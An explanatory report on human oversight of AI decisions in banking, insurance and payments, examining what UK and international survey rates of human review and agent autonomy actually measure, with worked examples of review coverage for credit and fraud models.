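# Human oversight of AI decisions in financial services: what the reported rates measure and how far they can be trusted

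## What does "human in the loop" mean when a financial firm uses AI?

"Human in the loop" means that a person must act on the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before that output takes effect. A bank that uses software to assess loan applications has a human in the loop if an employee must approve or reject each application, but not if the software's result goes straight to the customer. Banks, insurers and payment firms use AI for many such judgements, and they report in surveys and to supervisors that people oversee most of these systems. In Britain, the central bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, have surveyed firms about AI four times, most recently for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

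The Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, compared early rules for AI in finance with the rules for older statistical models. The key difference, according to its *Humans keeping AI in check* (2021), was that the AI rules put more emphasis on human responsibility.

The phrase "human in the loop" is loose, partly because several fields use it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses help train the model. Their own definition includes giving feedback and labelling data as well as making decisions. By that definition, a bank whose staff label old payments as genuine or fraudulent has a human in the loop, even if nobody there reviews live payments.

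### Three kinds of system

Most of the debate about oversight in finance concerns three uses of AI that predate today's chatbots and agents.

A credit-scoring system estimates how likely an applicant is to fall behind on a debt, using data such as past repayments, income and existing borrowing. The lender uses the estimate to decide whether to lend, how much, and at what price.

Transaction monitoring for money laundering searches customers' payments for patterns that may point to criminal money, such as a run of cash deposits just under a reporting limit. When it finds one, it raises an alert, which flags the transaction or customer for possible investigation. An analyst then closes the alert or looks further, and the firm reports to the authorities whatever still seems suspicious, often after the money has moved.

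A payment-fraud detection system scores a card purchase or bank transfer while it is under way, usually in a fraction of a second, and the firm lets it through, blocks it, or holds it for a check. A mistake can let a thief take the money or stop an honest customer from paying.

### One application, from data to decision

An invented loan application shows the general path that the three systems share. A woman applies online for £8,000. The lender's software gathers data from her form and from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. A model turns the data into a score, here an estimated 9% chance that she will default.

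The lender acts on the score using thresholds it has chosen. It approves applicants below 5%, declines those above 15%, and sends everyone in between to an underwriter, an employee who assesses loans. At 9%, the application becomes a referral, a case that the system passes to a person because of its score or a rule. The underwriter might ask for payslips before deciding. At 4% or 16%, the applicant would have received an automated decision, one that takes effect without a person examining that case. In the last step, the action, the lender either transfers the money or sends a letter of refusal.

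Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the loan example, "decline" on a screen is a recommendation if an underwriter has to confirm it but a decision if the refusal letter goes out regardless, even though both firms may use an identical model.

People set the thresholds, so a manager who lowers the upper one from 15% to 12% turns some referrals into automatic refusals without changing the model. A case also reaches a person only if the system or a rule has marked it as doubtful. Suppose the credit bureau has mixed another person's debts into the woman's file. The model might then give her a 30% chance of default, and the system would refuse her automatically, so no underwriter would see the mistake. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published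 by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases among its flawed assumptions. It warns that even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built in a mechanism for deferring to a person.

### Where a person can stand

There are six points along the path at which a firm can place someone.

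Before launch, a committee or a team of specialists can sign off the system. They see test results for past applicants, never a live case. *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), describes one such body, Mastercard's Governance Council, which reviews AI projects that an initial assessment has identified as high-risk. Low-risk projects go ahead without that review.

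Once the system is running, an underwriter can approve every loan or refusal before it goes out. A cheaper option is for the underwriter to handle only the cases the system refers. Alternatively, a supervisor can watch a dashboard of approval rates, average scores and error messages, with the power to halt the system. The supervisor would notice if approvals fell by a third overnight, but not if one applicant had a muddled credit file.

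The remaining two positions come after the decision. An auditor can sample past cases, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of the logs as an example of a sampling rate. It also calls for samples that contain different types of outcome, which is sensible because an auditor who reads only refusals will miss bad approvals. Finally, a member of staff can hear appeals, but sees only the customers who complain. Customers may not know that software decided their case, and those who received a loan they cannot afford have little reason to appeal.

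The usual terms fit some of these positions better than others. The underwriter who must act before a case can proceed is in the loop. The supervisor at the dashboard is on the loop, because the system acts by itself while the supervisor watches and can step in. "Over the loop" has no settled meaning. The PDPC treats it as another name for "on the loop", whereas DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand* uses it only for governance of the system as a whole. The broader sense is more useful because it names the people who approve a system, set its limits and audit it without handling individual cases. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "human in command" for much the same role, defined as ultimate authority over a system's objectives. Appeals fit none of these terms well, since a person reviews the case only when a customer asks.

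The labels also fit individual decisions better than whole systems. Kandikatla and Radeljić give financial fraud detection as an example of a human on the loop, as does DPEX Network, which describes analysts reviewing the alerts. Yet an analyst who must release a held payment before it can move is in the loop for that payment, while nobody is in the loop for payments the system cleared without review. Any single label for a firm's fraud system would miss part of this. Suade Labs, a maker of regulatory-reporting software that appears in the Singapore framework, avoids the problem by using two labels, with a human in the loop for the product's results and a human over the loop for tuning the model.

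### Why all six count as "human oversight"

Official definitions are broad enough to cover all of these positions. In its checklist, the EDPS uses "human oversight" to mean measures that reduce harm to individuals during and after a system's operation, and in its 2025 paper it accepts that oversight can also happen before deployment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term just as broadly, noting that oversight can take place when people design a system, while it runs, or when they inspect it later.

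This breadth is reasonable, because nobody can approve each order in high-speed trading, an example the PDPC itself gives, and a card payment leaves little more time. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance, expects firms to choose between approval before action, supervision while a process runs, and review by exception, depending on how much is at stake and whether they can reverse the action. For AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, favours a human in command. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the board's reason is that reviewing agents decision by decision does not scale. Officials at the Bank of England and the board go further in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article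 on the trade site Risk.net. They consider checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, and want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process.

A firm that reports "human oversight" of a system is not necessarily being evasive if no one reviews individual cases. But readers cannot tell from the phrase whether the oversight comes from an underwriter who reads every file or a committee that last met eighteen months ago.

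### What a reviewer needs in order to matter

Effective oversight takes more than putting a person at the right point. Sterz and colleagues (2024) hold that an overseer is effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted reviewer lacks), and intentions that fit the role. Both the EDPS and Faas and colleagues adopt this account. To meet these conditions, an underwriter or a fraud analyst needs information, time, authority and skill.

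A reviewer contributes most when she has information the system lacked. An underwriter who sees only the score and the data behind it can catch an obvious error, but otherwise she is repeating the model's calculation by hand. She adds more when she can telephone the applicant, read a letter that explains two missed payments, or find out that a credit file mixes up two people. Explanations of the model's reasoning are a weaker substitute for this information. The EDPS cautions that explanation tools mostly clarify routine decisions and may not reveal that a case is outside what the system can handle, which is when a reviewer is most needed.

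A firm can calculate how long its reviewers have for each decision by dividing their available time by the number of decisions in the queue. When Faas and colleagues asked volunteers to oversee an AI system that graded student tests, each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. This was a small workshop exercise and did not involve banking, but the same calculation applies to any review queue. The EDPS recommends limiting the workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other duties during oversight work.

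Staff can have formal authority to change an automated decision but little freedom to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally change the result, but the EDPS recounts that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Targets can have a similar effect even when nobody forbids changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued welfare recipients for supposed overpayments from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices, but management rewarded volume and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

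A reviewer must know lending or financial crime well enough to recognise a wrong answer, and must resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Automation also erodes the reviewer's skill. Mitchell and colleagues return to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are to step in. An underwriter who has spent three years confirming scores may no longer be good at assessing a loan from scratch. One remedy on the EDPS checklist is to test staff periodically without the system's help.

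### Three questions behind one rate

A survey that reports the share of AI systems with a human in the loop combines three separate questions into one number: whether a person is present, whether that person examines the case, and whether the examination changes wrong outcomes.

Suppose a lender requires an underwriter to click "confirm" before any refusal goes out. The lender can truthfully say that a person is present in every case, but if the underwriter confirms two hundred refusals an hour without opening a file, she examines none of them. If she instead has ten minutes per file and reads each one carefully, she examines every case. But she has only the information the model used and can't ask the applicant anything, so she agrees with the mistaken refusals along with the sound ones, and the applicants who were wrongly turned down are no better off.

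Mitchell and colleagues write, "The presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight." A workflow diagram can show that a person is present, but checking whether she examines the cases requires logs, which may record what she opened and for how long. Finding out whether her work changes wrong outcomes requires knowing which outcomes were wrong. That is hard even in principle in lending, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid.

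## What do the published oversight rates say?

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published the latest results of their survey of AI in British financial firms. Of the firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. These figures don't show that the other 98% keep a person in the loop, because a fifth of the firms have no agents and the rest may keep their agents within tight limits without anyone reviewing what the agents do case by case.

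Surveys by other bodies leave a similar gap. They cover how many firms use AI, how much autonomy firms allow it, or how worried firms are about losing oversight, but their headline results do not include the share of individual decisions that a person examines before they take effect.

### What British firms reported about their agents

The two authorities published their results on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), an article on a technology news site, 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Only 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents.

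With 105 firms, each firm accounts for almost one percentage point. The 80% corresponds to 84 firms and the 2% to two. One more firm with a broadly autonomous agent would have raised the 2% to 3%.

The results place agents at four levels of autonomy:

- **Decision support** (80% of firms): the agent helps a person to decide.
- **Action within predefined rules** (46%): the agent can carry out actions, within limits that the firm has set beforehand.
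- **Conditional autonomy** (22%): the agent needs a person's approval for certain actions.
- **Broad autonomy** (2%): the agent can start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time.

These shares add up to 150%, so firms must have been able to report more than one level. For example, a bank with one agent that summarises loan files for underwriters and another that resets staff passwords under fixed rules would appear in both of the first two groups. The share of firms using agents for decision support equals the share using any agents, so practically every firm with agents has at least one that supports a person's decisions. This reveals little about what those firms' other agents do.

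The share of firms with at least one agent that can act would be a more useful figure. DIGIT does not report it, but the published shares put it between 46% and 70%. The lower limit is the share of firms with agents that act within predefined rules, and the upper limit assumes that no firm reported more than one of the three higher levels. So although only two firms reported broad autonomy, about half of the firms, and possibly many more, have an agent that does more than advise.

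The amount of human review depends on the agent's level of autonomy. With decision support, a person is in the loop because nothing happens until someone uses the agent's output. With conditional autonomy, a person is in the loop for only some actions. With broad autonomy, a person is at most on the loop.

Action within predefined rules is the hardest level to interpret because it may involve less review of individual cases than conditional autonomy, even though it sounds more restrictive. Suppose a bank lets an agent refund any disputed fee under £20. The agent might pay hundreds of refunds a day that nobody reviews, and the bank could accurately report that the agent acts within predefined rules. Another bank's agent might refund small fees by itself but ask an employee about anything over £100. That agent has conditional autonomy, yet a person reviews more of its cases. Both banks have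 a human over the loop because people wrote the rules, but only the second also has a human in the loop, for refunds over £100.

### What the agents do

The tasks that firms give their agents are better evidence of caution than the 2%. The most common agents were for office productivity and writing code. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers, rising to 34% when DIGIT includes planned deployments. For sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, the figure was at most 9%, even including plans for the coming year.

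JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater explicitly ban AI from making trading decisions by itself, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a *Financial Times* report about the survey. These bans concern trading, so we cannot infer from them how the same firms handle loan applications or suspicious payments.

The survey's questions about agents probably also miss much of the automation in credit and fraud work. Conventional models can refuse a loan or block a payment without planning a series of steps, so a firm might reasonably not count them as agents. A lender could refuse thousands of applicants automatically and still appear in the survey only as a firm whose agents help staff write code.

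The wider survey covers other kinds of AI, but its mix has also shifted towards newer tools. Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported, and about 31% of all systems were in operations and IT. In the 2024 edition, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of systems.

### Policies before launch, monitoring afterwards

In the full survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. But only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and a similar share reported periodic reviews.

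The 94% is the share of firms with a policy, which may require a committee to approve every new system or only the riskiest ones, or may just set out general principles. It is therefore not the share of firms that require sign-off before launch. Even so, if about half of firms carry out ongoing monitoring, at least four in ten have a policy but do not report such monitoring.

Ongoing monitoring matters most for agents that act within predefined rules, because if nobody approves each action, the firm depends on someone noticing when the rules produce bad results. A firm with such an agent and no ongoing monitoring has a human over the loop at best. Readers cannot tell from the published percentages how many firms are in this position, because the firms with these agents could be the same ones that monitor them.

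Firms showed a similar preference for formal governance in the Bank of England's 2024 edition. The authorities asked firms which of 16 listed governance measures they used specifically for AI. The most common, reported by 84% of firms using AI, was having one or more people responsible for the firm's AI framework, followed by having an AI framework, principles or guidelines, at 82%. More than half of firms had nine or more of the measures.

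In 2024, when the authorities asked which metrics firms used to monitor how well their models worked, 88% of firms using AI chose accuracy and related measures. The much lower share reporting ongoing monitoring in 2026 does not show that monitoring has declined, because a firm can measure a model's accuracy without tracking it continuously, and different firms answered the two surveys.

Buying systems from outside suppliers makes oversight harder. Suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey, but 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, meaning most important to the business. Only 24% of firms told the authorities that they understood these external systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, as 凤凰网财经 reports. An employee who reviews a bought-in model's output may therefore work for a firm that cannot explain how the model produced it.

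### What the 2024 survey counted

For the 2024 edition, the authorities counted AI use cases, such as a model for detecting card fraud, and asked how far each one automated decisions. The 118 respondents included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. They reported that 55% of their use cases involved some automated decision-making and that 2% made decisions fully autonomously.

The Bank of England calls the category between these figures semi-autonomous. These systems can make a range of decisions by themselves but are "designed to involve human oversight for critical or ambiguous decisions". The lender in the £8,000 loan example would fit this description because it refers only middling scores to an underwriter, and a person might never look at most of its applicants' cases.

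Semi-autonomous systems made up either about 13% or 24% of use cases, depending on how the report is read. Its text gives the figure as 24% "of those" use cases with some automated decision-making, which literally means 24% of 55%, or about 13% of all use cases. But the figure for full autonomy beside it is a share of all use cases, and the 24% may have been meant in the same way. The chart does not settle the matter, because its title refers to use cases while its caption reads "Percentage of firms". Anyone quoting the result should therefore give both figures.

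The other 45% of use cases involved no automated decision-making. Some of these may have been tools that search documents or draft emails, which may not produce decisions about customers. The 45% therefore does not show that someone was reviewing decisions in all of these use cases.

The authorities also asked firms how material each use case was, based on factors such as the number of customers affected and the model's importance to business decisions. Firms rated 62% of use cases as low and 16% as high. The areas with the most use cases rated high were retail banking, general insurance, and the teams that handle risk and compliance. The report does not show how many of them were automated, so the 2% could include some of the most important systems or none of them.

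Large banks had a strong influence on the totals. The median firm had nine use cases, while the median large UK bank had 39 and the median large international bank had 49. One large international bank could therefore count for as much as five median firms.

The 2% figures from 2024 and 2026 measure different things, so their match is not evidence that nothing has changed. The 2024 figure is the share of AI use cases that made decisions fully autonomously, while the 2026 figure is the share of firms with at least one broadly autonomous agent. A firm with one such agent among 200 systems would count fully towards the 2026 figure, but the same system would barely have affected the 2024 figure.

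The share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. According to DIGIT, the authorities warn that changes in respondents and in the survey's scope limit direct comparison.

### The Cambridge survey

The broadest international evidence comes from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance produced it with the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and other bodies, and with support from Britain's Foreign Office. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 628 organisations completed online questionnaires: 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to the industry, and 130 central banks and other financial authorities.

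Among the financial firms, 52% were adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% past that stage. *An eye on AI in financial services*, Berchem's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, suggests that most of the more advanced users are fintechs (technology-based financial companies). Their products have regulatory rules and risk limits built in, so firms trust them with more autonomy in well-defined, repetitive tasks. In the British survey, such products would probably count as agents acting within predefined rules.

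The 52% in the Cambridge survey is well below the 80% in Britain, but the samples are very different. More than half of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey were fintechs, 37% had about 50 employees or fewer, and 58% were in emerging or developing economies. The Cambridge answers also date from most of a year before the British results came out, which is a long time given how quickly agents are spreading.

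The surveys differ similarly on whether firms use methods to explain their models' results, a question closer to oversight. In the 2024 British survey, 81% of firms using AI did. In the Cambridge survey, 50% of financial firms did, and the rest did not or were unsure. A reviewer in Britain might be more likely to have an explanation to work with, but the gap could also reflect the greater number of small firms in the Cambridge sample.

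The Cambridge team asked about human oversight in terms of risk. From a list of 22 risks, 55% of financial firms chose "loss of human oversight and collective forgetting" as one of the most important. The figure was 60% among established financial institutions, 51% among AI suppliers and 42% among regulators.

These figures do not measure how many firms have lost oversight, since a firm may fear a problem it has so far avoided. The option also combines loss of oversight with "collective forgetting", in which staff lose the knowledge they would need to take over from a system in a crisis. A bank whose underwriters approve every loan might choose this option because it doubts they could still assess a loan without the system.

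Firms worry about this more than their regulators do, possibly because regulators had other priorities. Of the regulators, 59% chose cyber and operational resilience, compared with 46% of firms. Firms may also see more of how staff use these systems day to day.

The report gives some support to the British finding that firms keep agents away from sensitive tasks. In it, Bénédicte Nolens and Jack Lee, of the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, describe workshops with supervisors and financial institutions, held as part of a project on explaining AI models. Participants reported a notably low appetite for using generative AI or agents where the stakes are high. Firms seem more open to older forms of AI. In the survey, 57% of financial firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection, and 54% for modelling credit risk.

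Checks after launch also appear weak. About two-thirds of the financial firms were not monitoring their AI models for bias, even though 42% of firms considered bias a leading risk.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance acknowledges that its results are self-reported. Participation was voluntary, so firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. The centre also found that few supervisors could supply better figures, since only 24% of the authorities that answered collected data on the industry's adoption of AI, and 43% neither did so nor planned to start within two years. Britain's regular survey is therefore unusual, which helps to explain why a result based on 105 firms attracts attention in China.

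### Why another survey reports more autonomy

A report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, appears to contradict the British survey. According to the news site CIO Dive, the report found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. About 58% of all the firms therefore had agents with some autonomy, compared with 2% in Britain.

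Most of this gap could come from different meanings of "autonomy". The British figure covers only agents that start and carry out actions with limited human involvement. If autonomy means that an agent can take at least some actions by itself, the British figure should also include agents that act within predefined rules and those that need approval only for certain actions. Between 46% and 70% of the British firms had an agent at one of these three levels, and the alliance's 58% falls inside that range. Firms in the two surveys might have similar practices, although differences between the samples could also explain some of the gap.

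The main results are not interchangeable, because the surveys differ in who answered and in what they counted.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, October 2026, as reported by DIGIT | 105 British firms with full responses, out of 196 | Firms with agents at each level of autonomy | Decision support 80%; action within predefined rules 46%; conditional autonomy 22%; broad autonomy 2% |
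| The same survey | The same 105 firms | Firms with each type of control | AI policies, principles or standards 94%; ongoing monitoring about half |
| Bank of England and FCA, November 2024 | 118 British firms | AI use cases | Some automated decision-making 55%; semi-autonomous 13% or 24%; fully autonomous 2% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, April 2026 | 352 financial firms worldwide | Firms adopting agents | 52%, including pilots |
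| The same survey | 342 of those firms | Firms that consider loss of human oversight a leading risk | 55% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, June 2026, as reported by CIO Dive | Financial firms | Firms with agents, and the share of those that give them autonomy | 62% have agents; 93% of those give them autonomy |

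## What share of decisions does a reported rate cover?

A survey that counts systems gives the same weight to an AI system that produces a few thousand outputs a year as to one that scores a hundred million payments. Review coverage, the share of all individual decisions that a person looks at before they take effect, matters more to a customer. A bank can accurately report a very high rate of human oversight by system even when its review coverage is close to zero.

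### One bank, several accurate rates

A hypothetical bank has 20 AI systems. In 18 of them, an employee approves every output, such as a draft letter or a summary of a company's accounts. Together these 18 produce 200,000 outputs a year. The bank also has a credit model, which decides 1,000,000 loan applications and refers 8% of them, or 80,000, to underwriters. Its fraud model scores 100,000,000 payments and sends 0.1%, or 100,000, to analysts.

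The bank therefore makes 101,200,000 decisions a year, counting each output as one decision, and its staff review 380,000 of them.

| What the bank counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with some human involvement | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Systems in which a person approves every output | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| All decisions | 380,000 of 101,200,000 | 0.4% |
| All decisions except payments | 280,000 of 1,200,000 | 23% |

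The fraud model makes nearly 99% of the decisions, so it almost entirely determines the third rate. It affects the first two rates no more than a tool that drafts letters does.

A count of firms is even less informative. A survey of a hundred such banks could report that all of them keep a person in the loop, and also that all of them let AI decide cases without one. This bank would probably describe its credit and fraud models as semi-autonomous under the categories of the 2024 British survey. It would then report no fully autonomous systems, although it makes more than 100 million decisions that nobody looks at.

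### Weighting by harm

Most of the hundred million payments are ordinary purchases that the fraud model rightly lets through, and customers would gain nothing from an analyst's review of them. One way to allow for this is to count only refused loans and blocked payments. Suppose the bank refuses 300,000 loans a year, 30,000 of them after an underwriter has looked at the application. It also blocks 100,000 payments, 20,000 of them after an analyst's check. Staff have then reviewed 50,000 of the 400,000 decisions that went against a customer, or 12.5%. That is about 33 times the rate for all decisions, although staff have done no extra work.

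The overall review rate also depends on how much worse a refused loan is judged to be than a blocked card payment. Staff review 10% of the refusals and 20% of the blocks, so any weighting gives a rate in that range. If one refused loan counts as much as ten blocked payments, the rate is 10.3%.

Neither version includes the harm from decisions in a customer's favour, such as a loan the borrower cannot afford or a transfer to a thief.

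The choice of denominator also affects real published figures. Upstart, an American company whose software assesses loans for banks and credit unions, reports that 91% of the loans made through it in the third quarter of 2025 were fully automated. The company divides the number of loans that needed no human involvement from Upstart by the number of all loans made. Refused applicants appear in neither number. The invented bank makes 700,000 loans, 50,000 of them after a referral, so by this method it would report 93% automation. It would still report 93% if it hired underwriters to review every refusal before the applicant was told, and they upheld every one.

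### From coverage to errors caught

A bank reviews decisions in order to correct the wrong ones, and review coverage does not show how many it corrects. The share of a system's errors that reviewers catch depends on three things:

*errors caught = coverage of errors × share of reviewed cases really examined × detection rate given examination*

Coverage of errors is the share of the system's errors that are in the cases it passes to a person. The second term accounts for reviewers who confirm a case without reading it. The detection rate is the share of errors that reviewers spot in the cases they do read.

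Suppose the credit model is wrong about 50,000 of its 1,000,000 applications, and 20,000 of those are among the 80,000 it refers, so coverage of errors is 40%. (A referral counts as wrong if the model's recommendation to the underwriter is wrong.) If the underwriters really examine three-quarters of the files, they read 15,000 of the mistaken ones. If they spot 60% of those, they catch 9,000, or 18% of the model's errors (0.40 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.18). The other 41,000 wrong decisions take effect.

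Even if the underwriters read every file sent to them and never missed a mistake, the bank would catch only 40% of the errors, because 30,000 mistaken applications never reach them.

The calculation assumes that underwriters are as likely to skip a file the model got wrong as one it got right. If they skip the files that look straightforward, and the model's mistakes tend to be in those files, they will catch fewer than 9,000 mistakes.

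Cases can also go unexamined because nobody gets to them in time. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud checks on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulation the payment goes through if no analyst has decided by then. Under one fixed rule for raising alerts, about 2% of alerts expired unreviewed when the bank scheduled its analysts to match the busy hours. When it spread the same working hours evenly over the day, 52% expired. When it kept the better schedule but halved the team, 77% expired. The exact shares depend on assumptions about how long a check takes. A bank that counted every alert as reviewed would miss the problem. If 77% of the invented bank's alerts expired, its analysts would review 23,000 payments instead of 100,000.

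The chain leaves out the mistakes reviewers introduce. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that analysts refuse 3% of the legitimate payments they check. At that rate, the invented bank's analysts could refuse nearly 3,000 legitimate payments a year.

### Why coverage of errors differs from coverage of decisions

If the bank referred 8% of applications at random, its underwriters would receive about 8% of the errors. But the system selects which cases to refer, and in the example it does much better than chance: the 8% it refers contain 40% of its errors. A referral rate of 8% is compatible with any coverage of errors from zero to 100%, because the 80,000 referrals could include all 50,000 errors or none.

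Referring only middling scores to a person works well if the model's errors fall in that range, but not if the model gives very high or low scores to cases it gets wrong, as with the applicant's muddled credit file. Fraud review has the same weakness when people judge only the cases a model flags. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) explains that firms commonly screen cases this way because staff time is short.

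An experiment outside finance shows how widely the share of decisions selected for human review can vary, even when accuracy barely changes. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the British Parliament into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the set-up. All eight versions matched human coders' labels between 68% and 70% of the time. She then flagged for human review any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. This rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the version.

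In the standard version, the rule would have sent about 65% of the wrong answers to a reviewer. Yorke does not report this share, but it can be calculated from her figures. The rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and accuracy was 69.6% overall and 83.6% among unflagged answers. Out of every 1,000 answers, then, 304 were wrong. About 105 of those were among the 640 unflagged answers, and the rule would have sent the other 199 to a reviewer.

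In another version, the model reasoned step by step before answering. The rule flagged only 0.9% of answers, and excluding them barely changed accuracy. It caught less than 2% of the errors.

Yorke cautions that the score in the step-by-step version may have come from before the model reached its final answer, so it may not have measured confidence in that answer. This makes the result a poor guide to reasoning models in general. But a bank could make the same mistake and still accurately say that people review every case the system marks as uncertain.

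A higher review rate may even mean that a system is worse at identifying its own mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on audits of patient records and calculated what share of cases a clinician would have to review for 76% of the final results to be correct. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time, yet GPT-5.4 would need review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in only 29.6%. These figures rely on assumptions about how well reviewers perform, but GPT-5.4's higher rate is not a sign of greater care.

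Chatrath and colleagues calculate the reliability of the whole arrangement as follows:

*reliability = share decided automatically × accuracy of those decisions + share reviewed × accuracy after review*

For the invented credit model, this gives 0.92 × 96.7% + 0.08 × 86.3%, or about 95.9%. Final decisions are wrong more often for reviewed applications than for the others, even though the underwriters correct thousands of them, because the model refers its hardest cases. Comparing the two groups would therefore wrongly suggest that the underwriters' reviews increase errors.

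Machine-learning researchers use "coverage" in almost the opposite sense. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses it for the share of cases that the system decides by itself. A supplier that advertises 92% coverage for a credit model may mean that people see only 8% of applications.

### When a low rate is sensible

The invented bank could not review all its payments. At six minutes each, the typical time in the Pix simulation, reviewing a hundred million payments would take 10 million hours, or the work of more than 6,000 full-time analysts. Reviewing only the 100,000 alerts would take about six analysts.

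Those thousands of analysts would also find little fraud. Pix handled 5.94 billion payments a month in 2025, and the scheme for returning stolen money accepted 0.0056% of them as fraud. That is about one payment in 18,000, excluding fraud that victims never reported. In the simulation, about one alert in 16 was a real theft from a victim. The rule flagged or blocked payments carrying 88% of the money that thieves tried to take, while six analysts handled the alerts from more than a million payments a day. The share fell to 43% when the model had no data on the receiving account's past payments. Zeimarani and colleagues consider their results optimistic, because nobody has published figures on how well real banks' models perform. Even so, reviewing around 0.1% of payments can address a large part of the harm.

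Asking people to approve more cases can also make their reviews worse. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that quality may fall when approval requests are too frequent or reviewers have too little time. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies people's roles in running AI systems, argues that someone who monitors a system and can really intervene may provide better oversight than someone who approves every case with little care.

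A low rate is therefore easiest to defend when errors are rare, the bank can correct them quickly, and the system refers most of them. The bank also needs to check some of the cases the system did not refer, or it will not know whether the system is referring most of the errors.

By these standards, the invented bank can more easily justify reviewing only 0.1% of its payments than only 8% of its loan applications. The credit model refuses 270,000 people a year without human review. At ten minutes per file, the bank would need about 28 more underwriters to read all of those refusals, and most applicants can wait a day for an answer. Reviewing every refusal is therefore feasible, though the bank might still decide that it costs too much.

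### What a reader can recover from a survey

A survey that counts systems measures the share of systems with a given kind of oversight, but it provides almost no information about review coverage. If the invented bank's 18 fully reviewed systems produced the hundred million outputs and its fraud model scored only 200,000 payments, the bank would still report 90% by system, but people would review about 99% of its decisions. The share of systems determines review coverage only at the extremes. For example, if a person approves every output of every system, review coverage must be 100%.

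Calculating a system's review coverage requires the number of decisions it makes in a year and the number of those that a person reviews. Neither the Bank of England's 2024 report nor DIGIT's account of the 2026 results gives these figures, though many firms could probably supply them from their own records.

Weighting by harm would also require data on outcomes, such as the number of refusals with and without review. The closest substitute in the 2024 survey is the materiality rating. It is a poor measure of harm to a refused applicant because it may reflect effects on the firm's solvency and profits as well as on customers.

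Nobody can use these surveys to work out what share of errors is caught. Firms may not know it themselves, because some errors leave no trace. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a firm may discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase go through. When the invented bank's fraud model blocks 80,000 payments by itself, the bank can't tell from its payment records how many of those payments were legitimate.

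## Where does a person enter a credit decision?

In the £8,000 loan example, a person enters only when the software refers an application to an underwriter. Real lending has more steps, and employees take part in several of them, though some have little power to change the outcome.

### The path of an application

The applicant first enters her income, her rent and the amount she wants to borrow. Software checks her identity, usually by comparing her details with official and credit-bureau records. An affordability check then subtracts her regular spending and debt payments from her income to see whether the remainder covers the new repayments. The affordability check is separate from the credit score, because someone with a perfect repayment record may still be unable to afford the loan. Failing either the identity check or the affordability check can end the application before a person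 looks at it.

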